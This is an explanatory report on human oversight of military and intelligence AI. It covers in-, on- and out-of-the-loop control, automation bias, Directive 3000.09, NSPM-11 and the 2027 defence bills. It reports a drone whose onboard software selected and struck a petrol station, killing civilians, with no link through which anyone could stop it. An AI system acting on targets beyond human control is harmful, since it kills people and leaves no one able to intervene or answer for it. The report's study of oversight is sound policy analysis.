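# Human oversight of AI in military and intelligence decisions: what it requires and how it is kept

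## What it means for a person to oversee a military or intelligence AI system

Human oversight of military and intelligence AI means the rules and working arrangements that let people direct, check and stop software that helps choose whom to watch, what to believe or what to strike. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such software to sort surveillance data, draft assessments and pick out possible targets, and some weapons use it to carry out attacks. Governments say that a person stays in control. The official American wording is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and many other states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", but neither phrase specifies what the person has to know or do.

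A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes a hypothetical strike on an enemy commander responsible for scores of deaths. Intelligence has located him in a compound in a crowded district. The identification is good, and the expected civilian harm is within the legal limit. But the compound is close to a site of great cultural significance, and the commander is in secret ceasefire talks that took months to arrange. He is about to leave, and nobody knows where he will go. Suppose that targeting software has ranked this strike first and an officer must now approve or reject it.

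The approval of the person overseeing a strike means little unless she knows what the software's ranking of targets is based on. "First" could mean the most valuable target, the surest identification or the target about to disappear. She also needs to know what data the software lacked, which probably includes any back channel known only to a handful of diplomats. She needs time to ask about such gaps and enough training to know that she should. If she says no, or not yet, the strike has to stop, and she should expect to answer for the result. Under British targeting doctrine, a lawyer considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. No fixed rule settles whether it should, so a target's high rank on a list cannot settle it.

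### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the person's role by its place in a "loop", the cycle from detecting something to acting on it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete the action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can stop it before the action takes effect. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that states have not agreed on these working terms as legal categories, and that the actual degree of control depends on how a system is built and used.

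Some guided missiles are "fire and forget" weapons, which means an operator picks the target and the missile then guides itself there. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, classes them as "in the loop" because a person chose the target. That class includes both an operator who has watched a building all morning and one who fires at a dot that a computer highlighted four seconds ago.

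An operator is "on the loop" when, for example, they watch an automated air defence system and can halt it. The system completes engagements without human action, but only within a narrow range of conditions and according to parameters that people set beforehand. The operator may have very little time to intervene. Much of the control lies with whoever set the parameters, perhaps days earlier, and careful limits may give people more control than a hurried approval would.

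A recent case of humans being "out of the loop" is a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026. Operators reportedly directed the drone towards the station, and onboard software then selected the object to hit, probably propane tanks. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the wreckage apparently contained no antenna for a link to an operator. Ukrainian commanders and investigators inferred this account from recovered parts, so it may change. If it is right, nobody could have called the drone off, although people had chosen the petrol station.

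The labels describe where a person sits in the process but not how much that person controls. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two reasons why being in the loop is not enough for control. The person may be able to influence some parts of the process but not those that matter more morally. Or the person may lack the information or the options to change anything, like someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on.

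### Systems that act and systems that recommend

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, says in a position paper that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026).

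A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends, but leaves the formal decision to a person. It may describe (flag a vehicle in an image), predict (forecast troop movements) or prescribe (propose a strike). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares autonomous weapons with decision-support systems across four phases of targeting: setting objectives, developing targets and choosing the means, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, while decision-support systems can influence several phases, including those in which the decision to use force takes shape.

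An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for an army truck can attack it at once. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, it causes harm only if a person acts on it.

The person overseeing a military or intelligence AI system ought to be a safeguard, but automation bias is a strong reason to doubt that they will be. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. A high approval rate doesn't prove this bias by itself, because the person may have agreed with correct recommendations or had no evidence against the wrong ones. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military* describes the bias as particularly pronounced under stress, and says an officer who launches an attack solely on the software's output serves as a "human rubber stamp". With such an officer,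 a system that recommends works much like one that acts, with a short delay, and Blanchard and Bruun accept that the distinction can blur in practice.

Most international rule-making has nevertheless concerned autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument on them, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026). The US directive on autonomy in weapons also leaves out systems that are not weapons. This is partly because autonomous weapons gave diplomats a vivid example early on, while decision support drew wide attention only after reports of its use in Gaza and Ukraine. A treaty can also ban or restrict a weapon more easily than a judgment made within a staff process. Another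 reason is probably that decision support keeps a person in the loop by definition, so it already appears to satisfy a rule that requires only a human decision.

Militaries appear to use AI more to support decisions than to carry out autonomous attacks, though the sources here don't directly compare the two. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes decision-support systems as fully integrated into current armed conflicts and used mainly "upstream of the use of force", in planning, targeting and the evaluation of attacks. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and the ten that congressional auditors surveyed included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. But autonomous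 attacks are no longer hypothetical. A Ukrainian developer said in June 2026 that drones had attacked Russian soldiers after losing their communications link. Campaigners have begun to shift their attention to decision support. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, called on states to halt AI target recommendation until international rules exist.

### Where AI enters, and what is left to decide

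Militaries and intelligence agencies can use AI at six points in their work, well before a weapon is launched and sometimes when no weapon is involved.

| Point of entry | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Gathers and filters images, phone signals and social media posts | Whose data the agency may collect, and for what purpose |
| Flagging people | Matches individuals to a pattern or a list | Whether this flag justifies watching this person |
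| Writing assessments | Summarises reports and drafts conclusions | Whether the sources support the conclusion, and how firmly to state it |
| Nominating targets | Finds and ranks possible targets | Whether the target is lawful, and whether striking it is wise |
| Releasing weapons | Selects and engages within set limits | Whether to activate the weapon, where and for how long |
| Warning of attack | Detects signs of an incoming strike | Whether the alarm is genuine, and what response it warrants |

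The points are connected, so checking only the final approval misses much of what shaped it. The ICRC warns that when several systems feed one decision, an error in one can compound or cascade through the whole planning process. If a phone number is wrongly flagged, the flag can be repeated in an assessment and then in a target file, and the officer at the end of the process may mistake one error for three separate confirmations. The War on the Rocks commentary describes a related danger, the "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander ever sees. Someone who carefully reviews the top ten targets can't see the eleventh, or why something was left off the list.

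### Five conditions for real oversight

The literature on meaningful human control offers the best material for a test, although its writers had weapons chiefly in mind. Article 36 (2016), the British non-profit organisation that coined the phrase, started from the premise that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. It proposed four elements:

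- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings;
- timely human judgment, with a chance to intervene;
- a framework of accountability.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven work from theories of moral responsibility and arrive at two conditions, both necessary. They call one of them tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. For the factual part they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target, and M the method that the officer relies on to find out. M tracks P if both of these hold:

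- if P were true, M would indicate that children are present;
- if P were false, M would not indicate it.

The word "were" extends the tracking condition to situations that have not occurred. Researchers found that an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies almost without fault relied on the snow behind the wolves. It would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. A system can score well on past cases and still fail completely at tracking, and a reviewer who sees only the score cannot detect the failure.

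The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects.

Five conditions for judging oversight in practice follow from these two accounts:

1. Information. The reviewer knows what the system recommends, on what evidence, how it tends to fail, and what is happening at the place or to the person concerned.
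2. Time. The reviewer can weigh that information before the effect and while it is still current. If the system keeps running, someone can step in.
3. Competence. The reviewer has the training, and in the circumstances the mental capacity, to judge the output.
4. Authority to refuse. The reviewer can reject, delay or stop the action, and the refusal takes effect.
5. Responsibility afterwards. Identifiable people answer for the outcome and know beforehand that they will.

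Both accounts imply that the person overseeing the system needs authority to refuse, though neither lists it separately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven name a lack of options as a way to lose control, and Article 36 points out that the law of war expects attackers to be able to cancel or suspend an attack. This authority should be listed separately because an organisation can supply excellent information to someone who has no practical power to act on it.

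Oversight can fail when the conditions for it are divided among several people. In one case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, the programmers know a weapon's limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will be. The commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Everyone acts in good faith, but nobody both understands the weapon and takes responsibility for its use. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. To be competent to deploy an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider, among other things, its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once.

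Time is the easiest condition to quantify, but the result depends on how many people share the work. War on the Rocks calculates about 86 seconds per targeting decision from the widely cited tempo of the 2026 war with Iran, a thousand strikes in 24 hours. That figure assumes one person approves every strike in turn. With twenty teams working in parallel, each decision would get almost half an hour. Even so, the concern about speed has reached public hearings. Oliverio (2026) reported such a warning from Washington in September, in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Gathering more information also takes time, and questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the minutes the machine saved.

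Scholars disagree about how soon before an attack a person must decide on it. Some want an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think a commander who follows proper targeting procedures keeps enough control even if nobody is involved at the moment of engagement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with the second group, because people can exercise control through technology and in advance, but they doubt that commanders now understand these systems well enough for procedure alone to be enough. Article 36 ties the requirement to the individual attack, which is the level at which the law of war requires a judgment. It worries that "an attack" will be stretched to mean a whole operation, so that one approval covers many separate acts of force. It also argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a system that operates independently over a larger area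 or for longer is under less control. This seems the better test, since it allows decisions in advance but takes into account how much each one covers.

States have not agreed on a threshold for any of the five conditions, although Article 36 acknowledged that each element needs its own standard of sufficiency. The test is therefore more useful for identifying missing oversight than for certifying that oversight is adequate. It also does not measure whether a decision was right. A commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack is in control, and is culpable for that reason.

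The same conditions apply to intelligence work with little change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their account to cover more than weapons, and they say that the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as seriously as military operations can. An analyst who cannot open the sources behind a machine-written summary lacks information just as the strike officer does. The main difference is that a wrong flag may never be discovered, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible afterwards.

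### The case for the software and the case for the person

Armed forces have good reasons to want these systems. *The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade*, a soldier's account also in War on the Rocks, describes how junior paratroopers watched drone video, wrote grid references in notebooks and passed them on by voice through several command posts. Each handoff took time. Satellites, sensors and phones also produce far more data than a staff can read, and software may notice what a tired analyst misses. The US government has argued that automated identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians, though this does not establish that they have done so in use. The ICRC, though unenthusiastic about these systems, accepts that well-designed tools could help forces choose less harmful weapons or alert them to civilians and protected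 emblems.

One reason to keep people in charge is that war is a poor setting for machine learning. Good data are scarce, the enemy uses deception, and training data quickly lose their value once the fighting changes. Better software would weaken that argument but not the legal one, which is that the law of war addresses human beings, who must judge whether a specific objective is lawful in the circumstances at the time. Article 36 expressly bases this point on the structure of the law, whatever future machines can do. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), adds respect for the dignity of human life as a moral reason.

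The other reason to keep human oversight even if the software improves is that someone must answer for the decisions. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government can name an officer as responsible for every strike, but if she lacked those things, convicting her would be unfair and a court might well refuse. The War on the Rocks commentary proposes easing the pressure on reviewers by having a second AI system test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could give a reviewer better information and perhaps save time, but she might also defer to the second system, and she would still need the authority to overrule both.

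## What US rules require

The main US rule on human control of AI in war is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which contains the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive is a policy, not a law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered a new version in June 2026, and Congress has been working on a bill that would put the same phrase into law. As of December 4, 2026, there was no reliable report of a new directive and the bill had not passed, so the 2023 text is still the one to consult.

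### The standard in Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the guidelines were meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects nobody intended to attack. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the revision, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", Breaking Defense reported. He attributed the timing to a Pentagon rule that directives need attention every ten years.

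The central rule requires weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Because the rule governs design, a weapon can comply if it allows a commander to exercise judgment, whether or not anyone does so on a given day. The rule also refers to the use of force in general, not to each target, so a decision to switch a weapon on in a certain area for an hour can count as exercising that judgment. A separate rule requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement. The directive's glossary defines some twenty terms but doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment".

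The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a "specific target group", and the weapon is meant to engage only that. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it against six tanks she sees at a crossroads, but autonomous if she sends it into a valley to attack any tank of that model, even if the hardware is identical. Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous only if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker, when it switches on, finds only what the operator chose.

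Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means that a person is on the loop and can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive also allows autonomous weapons that nobody can call off after activation. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and they check, among other things, whether the design allows appropriate judgment.

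Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the engagement or get more input from the operator. Commanders may not use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without specific approval. AI in weapons must also comply with five ethical principles the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. The table compares the directive's text with the five conditions for real oversight.

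| Condition | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Displays that trained operators readily understand, with feedback on the system's status; data sources that staff can audit | How much the operator must know about the target and the people near it |
| Time | A chance to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", for supervised weapons only | Any minimum time for a decision |
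| Competence | Certification that operators have trained in the system's capabilities and in using judgment | How well an operator must perform |
| Authority to refuse | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Whether a junior operator can stop a strike that a superior wants |
| Responsibility afterwards | Staff remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use | Which person answers for which error |

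The directive also explicitly allows some risk. Under its definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It doesn't mean getting the risk as low as possible by never engaging. That is a reasonable position for an armed force, but it leaves the department to decide what is acceptable, just as it decides what is appropriate.

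### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines or unexploded ordnance. It also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Horowitz added in 2023 that it does not cover science and technology work, the research that comes before a weapons programme.

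The exclusion of systems that are not weapons probably matters most, because it usually applies to decision-support software, but it draws the line in an odd place. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to cue possible targets to operators and to prioritise selected ones, so the directive covers ranking software built into a missile battery. It probably doesn't cover the same software if it runs on a server at headquarters and sends its list to the battery by message. Similarly, the directive covers an armed drone but not the unarmed drone that found its target.

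*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes treating the whole "AI-enabled kill chain" as a weapon system. The term refers to the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when and what to strike. The proposal would close the gap, but the department would have to decide which of the many programs a headquarters uses to support a strike, including maps and databases, need a weapons review. A separate rule for decision support might be easier to apply.

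Some rules still apply to systems the directive doesn't cover. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply whatever software a staff uses. The department's 2020 ethical principles cover its AI in general, and one of them requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Like the directive, the principles don't define "appropriate", and software that isn't a weapon doesn't have to meet the directive's requirements on displays, training and senior approval.

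### The claim that a human is always in the loop

Officials often describe these rules as stricter than they are. In a June 2026 statement for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cited Directive 3000.09 for the claim that a person "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous systems. The directive contains no such rule. It never uses the phrase "in the loop", and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator.

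The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate a weapon and always answers for the result. The rest of the statement fits this reading, since it places responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command" and not with the software. But that is true of almost any weapon, including one that searches for targets by itself for hours after launch, so it doesn't show that anyone approves a particular strike. The statement might also accurately describe current practice, but that practice could change without anyone breaking the directive.

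A second statement from the same month was more specific. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". The report is about a revision of the military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April without telling the public. The doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. It looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and to the possibility that the speed of future warfare will require "completely autonomous systems". It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but provides none. The chapter about the future doesn't order anyone to build these systems. Still, the doctrine uses "in the loop" in its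 strict sense and anticipates that some systems will move beyond it, so the officials' assurances shouldn't be taken as commitments.

### National Security Memorandum 25, 2024 to 2026

For about nineteen months, another set of rules covered some of what Directive 3000.09 leaves out. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, describes the memorandum as establishing governance frameworks for responsible use and applying mainly to government. The White House published the detailed rules at the same time, in a companion framework on AI governance and risk management in national security.

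The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, and from removing the human from the loop in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It prohibited other uses unless agencies met certain conditions. An agency could use software to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if it had tested the software rigorously and trained people oversaw it. An agency that circulated an intelligence report based solely on AI output had to warn readers of that.

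A second category, "high-impact" uses, covered AI output that was a main basis for a serious decision, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. For these uses, agencies had to assess the risks first, train operators to interpret the output and guard against automation bias, and establish who was accountable. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these steps. Even so, the framework dealt more directly with the reviewer than Directive 3000.09 does, because it applied to analysts and targeting staff whose software is not a weapon.

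Trump rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework, on June 5, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the decision calls the old memorandum outdated, says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates", and blames it for dependence on single suppliers. None of these criticisms is an argument against training reviewers or warning readers, but those rules were repealed too. The repeal took effect before the framework had a replacement, since the new governance policy was not due for another 90 days. Agencies may have kept their internal rules in the meantime, because the new memorandum tells them to revise their policies after the new guidance comes out.

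### Oversight in NSPM-11, clause by clause

The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about getting advanced commercial AI to soldiers and analysts quickly. It uses the phrase "human oversight" once, in a sentence accusing foreign competitors of having little regard for such oversight, and never uses the phrase "human judgment".

Clause 2(d), on accountability, comes closest to a rule about people. National security agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders, directors and heads of agencies are "responsible and accountable" for seeing that "these obligations", which concern speech, bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy, are met at every level. An officer who approves a bad strike may be held accountable under other rules, but this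 clause adds nothing to them. It also does not specify what the reviewers working under these leaders need to do their job. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that the memorandum "pays lip service" to rights and privacy. That is harsh, since naming accountable leaders has some value, but the ban on unlawful surveillance mostly repeats existing law.

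Clause 2(c) requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and restricts what suppliers can do to a system after delivery. Clause 6(f) defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed. The definition does not require a person to do the monitoring, or the correction to come before the harm. An operator with a stop button would satisfy it but, on the wording alone, so would a team that studied last week's strikes and adjusted the software. The 2020 ethical principles are stricter because they require the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

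Clause 3(a) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. The new version has to support adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The clause doesn't require the department to keep or drop the phrase about human judgment.

Clause 3(c) set the same deadline for a policy on AI in national security systems, the computer systems used for intelligence, military command and similar work. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems have to write the policy, which must include reporting requirements. It should match the rules for civilian agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require human oversight of high-impact uses, so the new policy could restore much of the 2024 framework, but it could also restore very little.

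Clause 3(d) requires a classified annex, also due within 90 days. Outsiders can't tell whether it contains strict rules on human approval or exceptions to them. Clause 5(c) requires a training curriculum on what AI can and cannot do, and is the clause most likely to help an individual reviewer. Under clause 7(c), the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the speed of the rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what would reduce the risks if the new directive sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. His office listed six questions, including how the department would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He asked for answers by June 26 but had none when he spoke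 to NOTUS, probably before that deadline.

### Whether the new rules have been published

No reliable report of a new version of Directive 3000.09 had appeared by December 4, three months after the deadline, and the same seems to be true of the governance policy. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the directive's update as pending.

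The website Tech Jack Solutions claims otherwise. In early June it described the update as "independently confirmed as having occurred", but admitted that its sources might be referring to an earlier revision. The page was online within about three days of Trump's order, so a finished rewrite is very unlikely, and confusion with the 2023 reissue would explain the claim. The page also misquotes the directive's standard as "appropriate levels of human control".

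A new directive could be circulating inside the department without having been published. The April targeting doctrine was unclassified, but it wasn't public until reporters obtained it. Someone who has to comply should work from the 2023 text and ask the department's lawyers whether an unpublished revision applies.

### The 2027 defence authorization bills

The National Defense Authorization Act is the yearly law that sets American defence policy and authorises spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for 2027 on June 10, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them, but would also write the human judgment standard into law.

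According to NOTUS, the draft would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The limits on nuclear use and tracking resemble prohibitions that disappeared with the 2024 framework. The limit on attack planning goes beyond Directive 3000.09 because it applies to decision support. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, made this point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said planners in the Iran war were asking software to decide which targets to attack and with what, and that the bill would require "some kind of governance" around that.

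The draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its target selection. The department would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, though this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

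But, as NOTUS points out, the draft does not define the judgment it requires. The list describes the machine and leaves out most of what the person has to do. An officer with a stop button, live data and a complete log could still approve strike after strike without questioning the software's recommendations, and nothing in the reported text would clearly prohibit this.

Several senators had proposed their own rules. Most of the committee's language follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted to ban three uses. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that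 some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide", however good the software is. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than some other Democratic proposals.

The bill's future is uncertain. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not debated its version because a vote to begin debate failed on July 14. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November 17, says that committee staff from both chambers are negotiating a compromise. The unresolved differences it mentions are a new military command for autonomous systems and limits on share buybacks by defence contractors, not the AI rules. The negotiators may agree on those rules, or the firm may have left them out because its clients care more about buybacks.

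On December 3 John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took the first procedural step towards a vote on a large combined bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that the bill would fund the government after December 11 and might also include the defence act. Thune said the text could come out on December 5 or 6. The parties were still arguing over whether to cut off money for the war with Iran. As of December 4 no compromise text was public, so it was impossible to tell whether the AI provisions had survived.

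If Congress passes nothing by January 3, 2027, both bills lapse and work starts over. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so a lapse would probably delay the AI provisions rather than end them. The president would still have to sign any new bill.

### The dispute over flexible wording

Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 directive was written to adapt to new technologies, and that he is not very worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said any AI policy may be out of date within six months. American diplomats in the UN talks have also argued that the rules should depend on context. An officer considering a strike on a house may have all morning to decide, but a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles can't approve each interception. A single rule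 strict enough for the strike would prevent the crew from defending the ship.

Critics argue that nobody can fail a standard that has not been defined. The *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. The Senate bill would address the Pentagon's power to rewrite the directive but would leave the phrase undefined.

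Suppose a programme office designs a weapon that circles over an area for six hours and attacks any radar it finds, and the office says the human judgment lies in the decision to launch. If the reviewing officials consider that appropriate, it is appropriate, because the directive gives no outside measure by which they could be wrong. The claim that the directive "cannot be failed" is therefore about right for its central phrase, but unfair to the directive as a whole. Other requirements can be failed, for example if the weapon drifts outside its area or its crew lacks the required training.

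ARI wants a human operator to decide whether to approve and engage each target, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This requirement is much easier to check, but it needs an exception for the ship. Congress could borrow the wording from the 2023 directive, which exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they target objects, not people, to defend bases or crewed vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one.

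The disagreement seems smaller than it first appears. Horowitz himself told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by legislating "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. The level of judgment can also vary with the situation and still be checked. A rule could require the department to write down, for each weapon and type of use, what level it considers appropriate, who exercises it and why that is enough. An auditor could then compare what crews do with what the department wrote. The 2023 directive comes close, since officials must verify that a design allows appropriate judgment in the way planners expect to use it, but they don't have to state what the appropriate level is. The Senate draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it, would preserve the data and logic behind a target's selection. Those records would document how the software selected the target better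 than they would document the officer's reasons.

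## What other governments and international agreements require

Britain, NATO and most of the states in the UN weapons talks have their own phrases for the human role in military AI, and most are as open to interpretation as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The law of war applies to all these states, but no treaty deals specifically with AI in weapons. So far governments have added national policies, alliance principles, voluntary declarations and an unpublished understanding between the American and Chinese presidents.

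### What conduct would break each standard

The standard that applies determines whether a crew may launch the weapon described earlier, which circles for six hours and attacks any radar it finds.

"Meaningful human control" is the most demanding of the general phrases. In comments on an early draft of the UN text, Article 36 (2024) supported a passage that also treats a weapon as autonomous if it requires "only nominal human input after activation". Without that passage, a government could add a button, tell an operator to press it for every target, and declare that the weapon was no longer autonomous. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of control. The radar crew would therefore break the standard if none of them knew which signals the weapon responds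 to, which an investigator could find out by questioning them. But supporters of the standard haven't agreed how much the crew has to know, or whether six hours is too long.

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise the weapon in real time or control it through limits they set in advance, so the crew could probably launch the radar weapon after choosing a sensible area and duration. The standard is hard to break because the ministry that uses the weapon also judges what the context requires. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of an autonomous weapon, but it declined.

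The ministry's internal rulebook, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), sets firmer procedures. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and refer riskier projects to more senior people for approval. A team that skips the assessment breaks the rule whatever the context. JSP 936 also applies to AI outside weapons, so it covers targeting software at a headquarters, which the US directive probably doesn't cover. However, a project can follow all these procedures and still give reviewers only a few seconds to assess each target.

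NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the Pentagon's 2020 principles and also refer to appropriate judgment and care. Governability is the easiest to apply because, like its American counterpart, it calls for an off switch, so a radar weapon that nobody can call off would be hard to reconcile with it. But NATO has no court or inspectorate that could find a member in breach.

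The Red Cross proposal mostly restricts the weapon itself. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people, and restrict the rest. ICRC official Cordula Droege said in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* that the aim is a treaty with "red lines that should never be crossed", not a ban on all autonomous weapons. Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed restrictions that include limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of use. The radar weapon might be allowed if its crew used it briefly over empty terrain, but the same aircraft with software that searches for soldiers would be illegal, however well the crew understood it.

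| Wording | Conduct that would break it | Conduct that remains arguable |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | An operator approves targets by reflex, without understanding the situation | A crew launches a weapon it understands well, over a large area for hours |
| Context-appropriate human involvement (UK) | A force uses a weapon whose targets and limits no person set or supervised | A commander sets the limits once and nobody watches afterwards |
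| NATO principles | Nobody is responsible for a system, or nobody can deactivate it when it misbehaves | Staff can explain a system's output only in general terms |
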